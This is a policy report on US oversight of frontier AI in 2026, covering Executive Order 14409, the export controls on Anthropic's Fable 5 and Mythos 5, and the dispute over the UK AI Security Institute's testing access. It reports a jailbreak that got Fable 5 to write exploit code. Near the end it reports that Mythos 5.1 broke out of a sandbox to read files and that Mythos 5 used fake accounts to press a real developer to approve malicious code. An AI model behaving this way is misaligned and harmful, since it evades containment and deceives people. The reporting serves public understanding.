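| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Works with industry on securing data centres and advanced models, which can include joint testing |
| Treasury | Helps to develop the benchmark and the framework; leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| CISA | Helps to develop the benchmark and the framework; helps operators of critical infrastructure to obtain tools |
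| ONCD | Its director advises on the benchmark, the framework and each designation |
| CAISI | Tests models under its own voluntary agreements; its parent, NIST, advises on the benchmark and the framework |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy and reports on risks, opportunities and the government's role |

ONCD has more influence than its advisory role suggests. It reportedly briefed the leading developers before Trump signed the order, according to WilmerHale. In May it was also developing a separate plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, Axios reported. But the order gives ONCD no power to designate a covered model and no authority over foreign testers, so it did not clearly authorize ONCD's reported request about AISI in September.

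The role of the NSA's centre comes from National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued on 5 June, three days after the order. It directs several security agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's summary calls the NSA body the AI Security Center, presumably an earlier name for the Super Intelligence Security Center. The memorandum allows for information-sharing, joint testing and technical help, so the centre could test models alongside a developer. The director of the NSA still decides whether a model is covered.

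The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump announced it on 4 October and chose Clayton to lead it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend federal action. If the count began with the announcement, its report would be due in early February 2027.

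The force will also review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response under its existing powers. Its announced tasks don't include testing individual models. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) notes that Clayton heads the whole intelligence community, which includes the NSA. The force's named leaders don't include the national cyber director or anyone from the Commerce Department, so it may shift influence away from ONCD and CAISI.

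#### Whether the order took CAISI's work away

Some officials believed that the order had a new group do work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources described the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports while the administration carried out the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston disputed that one agency had lost to another, calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contribute.

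The order does not mention CAISI or cancel its agreements with developers. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is one of the agencies that officials must consult about the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about an individual model. CAISI's staff could therefore contribute expertise to the benchmark without having a guaranteed say when the NSA applies it.

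The order seems to have taken the decisive judgement on cyber risk away from CAISI but left it much of the testing. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Reviews under the order may draw on its evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). WilmerHale's lawyers treated the NSA's work as an additional classified layer and advised developers with CAISI agreements to consider how the two would fit together. The cyber benchmark does not affect CAISI's work on biology and chemistry. CAISI and the NSA still cooperate, and they issued joint guidance on 16 October.

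### Whether a developer can refuse

Formally, a developer can refuse at every step. Trump asked officials to design a "voluntary" framework, and he attached no penalty for staying out. Just Security notes that he would have needed an existing or new statute to make the scheme compulsory lawfully, and the order invokes none. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

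The ban on licensing, however, covers only what this section of the order authorises. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers point out that it does not extend to export controls, and that a model covered for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. They also note that the Biden administration used an older law, the Defense Production Act, to require information from AI developers. Because the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, a developer under pressure would probably have to sue under another law.

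A company can also lose business by staying out of the framework. Levi and colleagues warn that it may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources and become a trusted partner for other companies' models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusal could attract national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. These are lawyers' predictions, made before anyone had seen the framework operate.

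Critics of the administration say that events in June had already shown what could happen to a developer that refused. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer and that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used almost the same words, complaining to Semafor about a "de facto licensing regime".

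OpenAI's statement supports part of this argument. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, OpenAI did not want government control over access to become "the long-term default", but it thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. OpenAI was evidently under some pressure, since it followed a procedure it objected to.

The evidence that officials would punish a developer for declining a review is weaker. RUSI traces the controls on Anthropic to national security concerns and a dispute over a possible jailbreak, which is different from refusing to show the government a model. Both episodes also came before officials finished the framework, so they show how the administration behaved without an agreed procedure. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. No public account describes a developer being punished for declining a review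 under the finished framework, though the secrecy would make such a case hard to find.

Large developers may not want to refuse. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies' wish to be in the government's "good graces". Early engagement lets a company influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with the national security agencies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Just Security argues that the leading companies can also protect their position, because they help write rules that their smaller rivals can't see.

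The scheme could also become less voluntary over time. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark would be a foundation for a mandatory system, since any such system would need a way to determine when a model had become dangerous. Congress would have to pass a law to create that system, but WilmerHale's lawyers describe how the framework's terms could gradually become part of government purchasing standards and contracts without one. A developer could then still refuse an early review but might have to give up selling to the federal government.

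## How one government can keep a model from another's testers

Executive Order 14409 gives American officials no power to keep a model from AISI. Between June and September 2026 they used, or reportedly used, other means, which the table lists from most to least binding.

| Means | Legal basis | Penalty for ignoring it | Speed | How it reaches AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though lawyers dispute whether it covers the use of a model | Civil and criminal penalties | Immediate; Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply | AISI is a foreign body, so the developer needs a licence to give it the model |
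| Government approval of recipients | An export-control order, if one is in force; otherwise none that officials have made public | The same penalties if an order is in force; otherwise none in law | Two weeks from the June order to the first approved list | AISI needs a place on the list |
| Request to limit a release | None | None in law | Immediate if the developer agrees | AISI loses access if the limit covers testers as well as customers |
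| Request about one recipient | None | None in law | Immediate if the developer agrees | Officials name AISI, and everyone else keeps access |

Only an export-control order binds a developer by itself. The other means work largely because officials could issue one.

### When access counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. It usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head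 Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters also need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, export regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, even though nothing has left the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

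It is much less clear whether a foreigner who uses a closed model over the internet receives an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the existing law was inadequate.

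The government could reply that a model's answers leak its technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the regulations exclude the machine-readable version of an ordinary program from deemed exports, even though rivals can reverse-engineer that too.

Rozenshtein considers a different argument, that a model's instructions for a cyber-attack might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This could justify controls on some of the model's answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that the model's safeguards were too weak to block those answers. He finds the legal framework at least "facially plausible", a more favorable view than the Harvard one, but nobody had tested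 it on an AI model before June 2026.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. The US government and AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

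Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted within about 24 hours. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

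Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

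Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that worry. But they know of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

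Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the directive did not order it to cut off Americans. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company left its other models running. It could switch the two models off quickly because they were closed and ran on servers it controlled.

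### The dispute over the reason

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a detailed account of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

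Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Its staff found that several less capable models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model they tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

Many security experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They accepted that models of this class could find and exploit vulnerabilities but argued that other models had comparable abilities. They called the ban "unilateral disarmament" of Western cyber defenders. iTnews reported 42 signatures in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, and The Stack reported more than 60 by 15 June.

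Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, signed the letter and called the directive misguided. She argued that Anthropic could not block requests of this kind without making the model worse at repairing software. She had read the research, but she was not neutral, because Anthropic had given it to her and asked for her assessment. Anthropic's eventual fix partly supports her argument. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By Anthropic's count, it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

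The public evidence favors the critics on the technical question. They made specific claims that others could check, while Kessler gave only a general assurance that the government makes its own assessments. Officials may have had classified evidence. They could also reasonably worry about leaving a model available to hundreds of millions of people while experts argued over a possible weakness. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the concern may have been legitimate and rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately cutting off its allies.

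Some also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new directive. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the idea that they cared only about Anthropic, although they treated OpenAI much more gently.

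William Reinsch, who once ran US export administration, sees no clearly right answer. He writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that weak controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones cost American companies revenue and encourage foreign buyers to find other suppliers. Rasser proposes giving officials options between leaving a model alone and shutting it down. Under his proposal, a narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

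### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the directive on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. According to Bove, the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls on Fable 5 remained and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

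On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Although the formal controls had ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic had chosen to negotiate rather than sue. Besides the new classifier, it promised the US government expanded early access to models that advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered computing power for the government's tests and staff to work beside its evaluators. The announcement included no matching promise to AISI, so the dispute strengthened the US government's claim to see Anthropic's models early.

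### Whether AISI lost access too

AISI very probably lost access to both models on 12 June. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the regulations define foreign persons to include bodies not incorporated in the United States, and AISI is a British government institute. Anthropic announced no exception for testers when it switched the models off. The models' partial return on 26 June could not have helped AISI, because Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations.

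The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wrote that AISI could not help Anthropic address the vulnerabilities while the ban lasted, according to The Stack. But he worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic, and may have drawn the same inference from the directive. The British government's statement, in Q Radio's *Anthropic withdraws access to powerful AI model after US government order*, mentioned contact with Washington and Anthropic but not AISI's access.

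Any gap had ended by 28 July, when AISI was running a cyber evaluation with Mythos 5, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. It could have ended as early as 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

The ban came too late to stop AISI's first tests, but it probably interrupted the follow-up. On 9 June Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, had reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim that no tester had found a complete one. CAISI then tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic reported that its researchers found them extraordinarily strong. AISI would have been an obvious choice to test the new safeguards because it had experience of defeating the old ones, but it probably could not do so while the licence requirement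 lasted.

### Government approval of partner lists

The annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June was a government-approved list with legal force, because supplying Mythos 5 to any foreign person not on it still required a licence. In July, reports emerged of a more lasting arrangement with a less clear legal basis.

On 17 July CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. The White House would do this through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* presented the change as already under way, but other summaries were more cautious. According to Quartz (2026), Gold Eagle "would" create a body with this authority, and according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s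 Most Powerful*, future rollouts "could" require approval. All three relied on CNBC's unnamed sources, so they do not independently confirm its report.

The White House disputed the report. An unnamed official told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily and that the government gave no "approvals for AI releases". This contradicts the report's overall impression more than its details, because CNBC's sources were describing approval of the organisations that receive a model, not of the release itself. The executive order already has developers and the government choose trusted partners together, and a developer that never overrules an official's objection has in effect given the government a veto.

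The list of trusted partners stayed private along with the rest of the August framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether AISI is on it. A developer could also give AISI access as a tester, outside the developer's partner programme. Eleven days after CNBC's report, AISI was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's newest models, so it either had approval or didn't need it.

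The European Union's cybersecurity agency waited longer, beginning its tests of Mythos 5 only in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, before the export controls intervened, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Neither account establishes whether American officials were responsible for the delay after 30 June.

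### The request about GPT-5.6

In June 2026 ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The article described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

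The request had no known legal force. Officials had not yet written the framework under Executive Order 14409, and no export-control order covered GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed anyway, hoping for a wider release. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge because the White House had made this request, while the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

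Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo obtained by The Information. OpenAI was milder in public, saying it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. The claim that OpenAI needed officials' permission, rather than just telling them who would receive the model, comes from the leaked memo.

Neither Axios nor CNN mentioned foreign testers. AISI could have kept its access during the restricted launch if the limit applied only to customers, but it would have needed the government's agreement if the limit applied to everyone outside the approved group. The July test came after OpenAI's wider release, so it is not evidence for either reading.

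### A request about one recipient

Officials can also ask a developer to withhold a model from a single institution, as ONCD reportedly did with AISI in September. Such a request has little effect on the developer's business, because its customers still receive the model on time. Officials can make the request in a private conversation, and the developer can comply by not sending the model.

Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether the government or the developer made the decision. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, the first time it had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not answer ITPro's request for an explanation.

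### Why a company might comply with a request

In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, which is their main incentive to cooperate. Sources at leading AI companies had told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House, which Axios linked to a wish to avoid "more draconian steps".

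The June directive made this threat credible even though its legal basis was doubtful, because a company that ignores such an order risks criminal penalties and cannot count on a court to rule within 90 minutes. Cooperating beforehand does not guarantee protection either, since Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and still received the order. But by the administration's account, Anthropic had also refused a request immediately before the directive, and other developers will have noticed that.

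Export controls are also well suited to enforcing a request to withhold a model from AISI. An order against foreign access would stop a developer from sharing the model and could disrupt its business. Using that power against a close ally's testing institute would be politically awkward for Washington, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened to do so in September. A developer might still comply with the request to avoid risking such an order.

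Anthropic also had money at stake in June. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had filed for a stock market listing. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could obstruct that listing. By contrast, a developer that turns AISI away loses useful testing and some British goodwill, but it can still do business.

A company may also think the government is right. Anthropic believes officials should have the power to block unsafe deployments, provided they use a transparent process set out in law. Its objection in June was to the evidence and the procedure. A developer that takes security seriously could accept a short American first-access period on its merits, particularly for a model with new cyber capabilities.

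### How a company could resist

The simplest response to an informal request is to decline it or ask officials for a written order that cites their legal authority. The officials would then have to drop the matter or use a power that a court can review. The danger is that they might use that power, as Anthropic's experience suggests.

A company can challenge an order in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no law authorized the directive. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so Legion had no active ban to overturn. A company that has received only a request would have even less to challenge.

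HSF Kramer's lawyers suggest that negotiation may produce faster and better results than litigation, and Anthropic had its models back within three weeks. But a developer negotiating for its own customers has little reason to use its influence on AISI's behalf. The June directive allowed for licences, so the developer could instead apply for one to give AISI the model. This would at least make officials decide openly whether they objected to a British government tester or to foreign users in general.

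Publicity is another option. Anthropic announced the directive the day it arrived. Within a week, the security experts had published their letter and members of Congress had sent Commerce their own questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the reversal. A request about one tester would probably attract less attention than the loss of a product millions of people were using.

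Developers would be in a stronger position if they agreed on common terms of access for testers. RUSI argues that each company would otherwise negotiate with Washington alone. After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale might have narrowed the argument over Fable 5, but it would not settle which governments may test a model.

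Companies can also make commitments to foreign customers in advance. Microsoft has promised Europeans that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. That pledge concerns orders, so it offers little protection against an informal request.

During the June shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. With reliable identity checks, it could keep a model running for Americans if officials banned foreign access again. AISI would still be shut out, and the administration would face less pressure from American users to lift the ban.

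## The American request of September 2026 and its withdrawal

The dispute over AISI's access began in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The June export controls had ended two months earlier, and no new order to Anthropic is public.

Much of the evidence comes from people who spoke anonymously, so the table gives the basis for each of the main events.

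| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Document: Anthropic's announcement |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that AISI did not get the model before release | Unnamed people |
| September | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledges the lack of access to the Commons Business and Trade Committee | Document: a letter from a named official |
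| 24 September | Politico reports ONCD's request | Unnamed people, including a senior American official |
| 25 September | Bloomberg reports that a British official has confirmed Politico's story | Unnamed official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision | Press report without White House comment |
| 12 October | AI minister Kanishka Narayan announces that AISI is testing the latest models | Named minister, in a speech |
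| November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 after AISI has tested the underlying model | Press report; Anthropic's system card has a section on AISI's tests |

In these reports, no named American official defends the request, and neither company confirms receiving it. The evidence that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the reason.

### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

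Anthropic released two versions of one model on 1 September, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 had the company's standard safeguards and was generally available. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only certain US organisations could use it. AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer from that day, but only with the model's safeguards on.

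Anthropic announced that it was coordinating with the US government "to expand access to a broader set of domestic and international partners" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This suggests that officials had some say over who received the model. It also fits CNBC's July report, relayed by The Next Web, that the government would approve Anthropic's partner list. But the quoted passage does not mention ONCD or make clear whether "partners" includes government testers.

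The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to similar organisations in the United States but not to AISI. According to ITPro, British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the account of concern inside AISI and the British government to people familiar with the matter. The complaint at this stage was about Anthropic and other companies, and the reports of a White House request came two weeks later.

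The British government responded publicly by pointing to a different model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had "only last week" tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The government had been less forthcoming in January, when an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the government names some models and not others, its silence about a particular model is weak evidence that AISI did not have it.

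De Zoete was more direct in his letter to the committee. He acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 and added that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Mint quotes him as writing, in AISI's defence, that its relationships with developers allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This defence is reasonable if AISI can tell which models those are, but it may not be able to until somebody has tested them.

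The committee already had a grievance with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, committee chair Liam Byrne complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's July request for a meeting (Byrne, 2026). AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and he did not mention Mythos 5.1.

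If De Zoete is right that no foreign organisation had Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was not singling out AISI, and a release limited to Americans would have excluded the institute even if ONCD had never mentioned it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, however, presents the White House request as the reason Anthropic withheld the model. According to Stan, Politico reported only that Anthropic "appears" to have complied. The published accounts don't date the request, so ONCD could have made it before or after 1 September.

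### What ONCD reportedly asked for

On 24 September, Politico attributed the request to ONCD, the White House cyber office. According to Axios, the same office had asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first "because they're American companies", and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

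An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. This makes it somewhat more credible, because the news was awkward for the British government. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, during a trip on which he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety. Other British officials were playing down the effect of the request, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard. But the official who confirmed the story may have known only what the Americans or the companies had told the British government.

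The accounts differ on the purpose of the request. Stan and Mint report that the White House wanted to secure *American systems* before the models went to partners, while Business Standard reports that it wanted to make sure *American-made models* were secure.

How long AISI would have to wait depends on which of these purposes applies. To secure American systems, officials and companies would use a model to find flaws in their own networks and then repair them, which could take much longer than testing the model. To check that a model is secure, officials would only have to test it and its safeguards. AISI does this kind of testing itself, so it could help directly with the second purpose.

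It is also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Its subheading describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. The other accounts name only Mythos 5.1 as a model that AISI did not receive. The three newer models had already launched when Politico published its story, so a request to withhold them could have affected only earlier tests or access to versions with fewer safeguards.

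Some news reports used stronger words than "request". LBC called it a "ban", and in October Bloomberg described a policy that "required White House approval". Politico reported that the White House had *asked* the companies. None of the reports identifies a legal power behind the request.

### Whether American testing already came first

The senior official's claim about "every new frontier model" could be true even though AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials could have tested the model before AISI did, with both finishing before OpenAI released it.

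The Cabinet Office's phrase "only last week" slightly supports this. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and ITPro published the statement on 9 September. Taken literally, the phrase means that AISI tested the model within a few days of its release, as the second tester in a sequence would. But the spokesperson may have been thinking of the release date, and AISI could have begun testing earlier.

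The tests of Anthropic's June models also fit the official's claim but don't confirm it. Before the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break them, according to Quartz. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both governments evidently had early access, but neither statement gives the order in which they tested the models.

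Alternatively, the policy may have been new. Business Standard called the request a "change of US policy", which contradicts the official's description of a standing practice. If officials adopted the policy after AISI had received Astra, AISI's access did not conflict with it, but the official was wrong to claim that the policy applied to every new model.

Sequential testing also does not fully explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released it two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. If American testing had finished by then and was the only condition, AISI should have been free to receive Mythos 5.1 in early September. Most likely, a second restriction limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations and did not apply to Astra. Officials may have wanted American defenders to use the model first because they wished to secure American systems.

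The public evidence on who tested each model looks like this:

| Model and launch | AISI before release | Other testers before release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes, according to Anthropic and a British minister | US government, according to Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1, September | No, according to de Zoete | Similar US organisations had access, according to the Financial Times |
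| GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes, according to de Zoete and the Cabinet Office | US government first, if the senior official's claim is correct |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September | Unclear; Kelly suggests not | US government, if the same claim is correct |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Yes, according to Help Net Security | METR and Frontier Design, according to the same report |

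At least one outside tester examined Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, that a partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and did not name the partner in that passage, but the partner was presumably American, based on de Zoete's account.

### The case for American priority

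The senior official gave two reasons for the United States to test first, the security of American systems and the nationality of the companies. The security reason is more substantial. A model with strong cyber skills can find flaws in software that banks, hospitals and government departments already use. The software's owners then have to confirm each flaw and write and install a fix. Until they finish, anyone else with the model may be able to find and exploit the same flaws.

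Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Finding unknown flaws is harder to measure, but a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 when his team searched for vulnerabilities in Firefox. If each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed, even a short period of first access could be valuable to defenders.

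The nationality of the companies is a weaker reason for making Britain wait. The US government should see the models early because the companies operate under American law and it would have to deal with much of the damage if one of their models caused a disaster. But it would learn just as much by testing a model at the same time as AISI.

A defender of the request could add that an unreleased model is safer when fewer organisations hold it. Every extra tester means more staff and computers from which something could leak, and American officials have less control over a British institute than over their own agencies. Mint inferred that the White House might have been worried about foreign governments having powerful models before American officials had assessed them, but the quoted American official did not make this argument.

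The danger depends on the kind of access. If a tester has a closed model's weights, a thief could steal them from the tester's computers. A tester who uses the model through the developer's servers can still leak what it learns, but the developer can cut off its access at any time. Anthropic had also given Mythos 5.1 to a number of private American organisations, so giving it to AISI, part of an allied government, would probably not have added a serious risk unless AISI was unusually insecure.

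### AISI's own testing incident

The best evidence for that argument came from AISI itself, which disclosed in August 2026 that agents had attacked outsiders during its cyber testing. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. If the developer had approved it, the code could have reached the software's other users.

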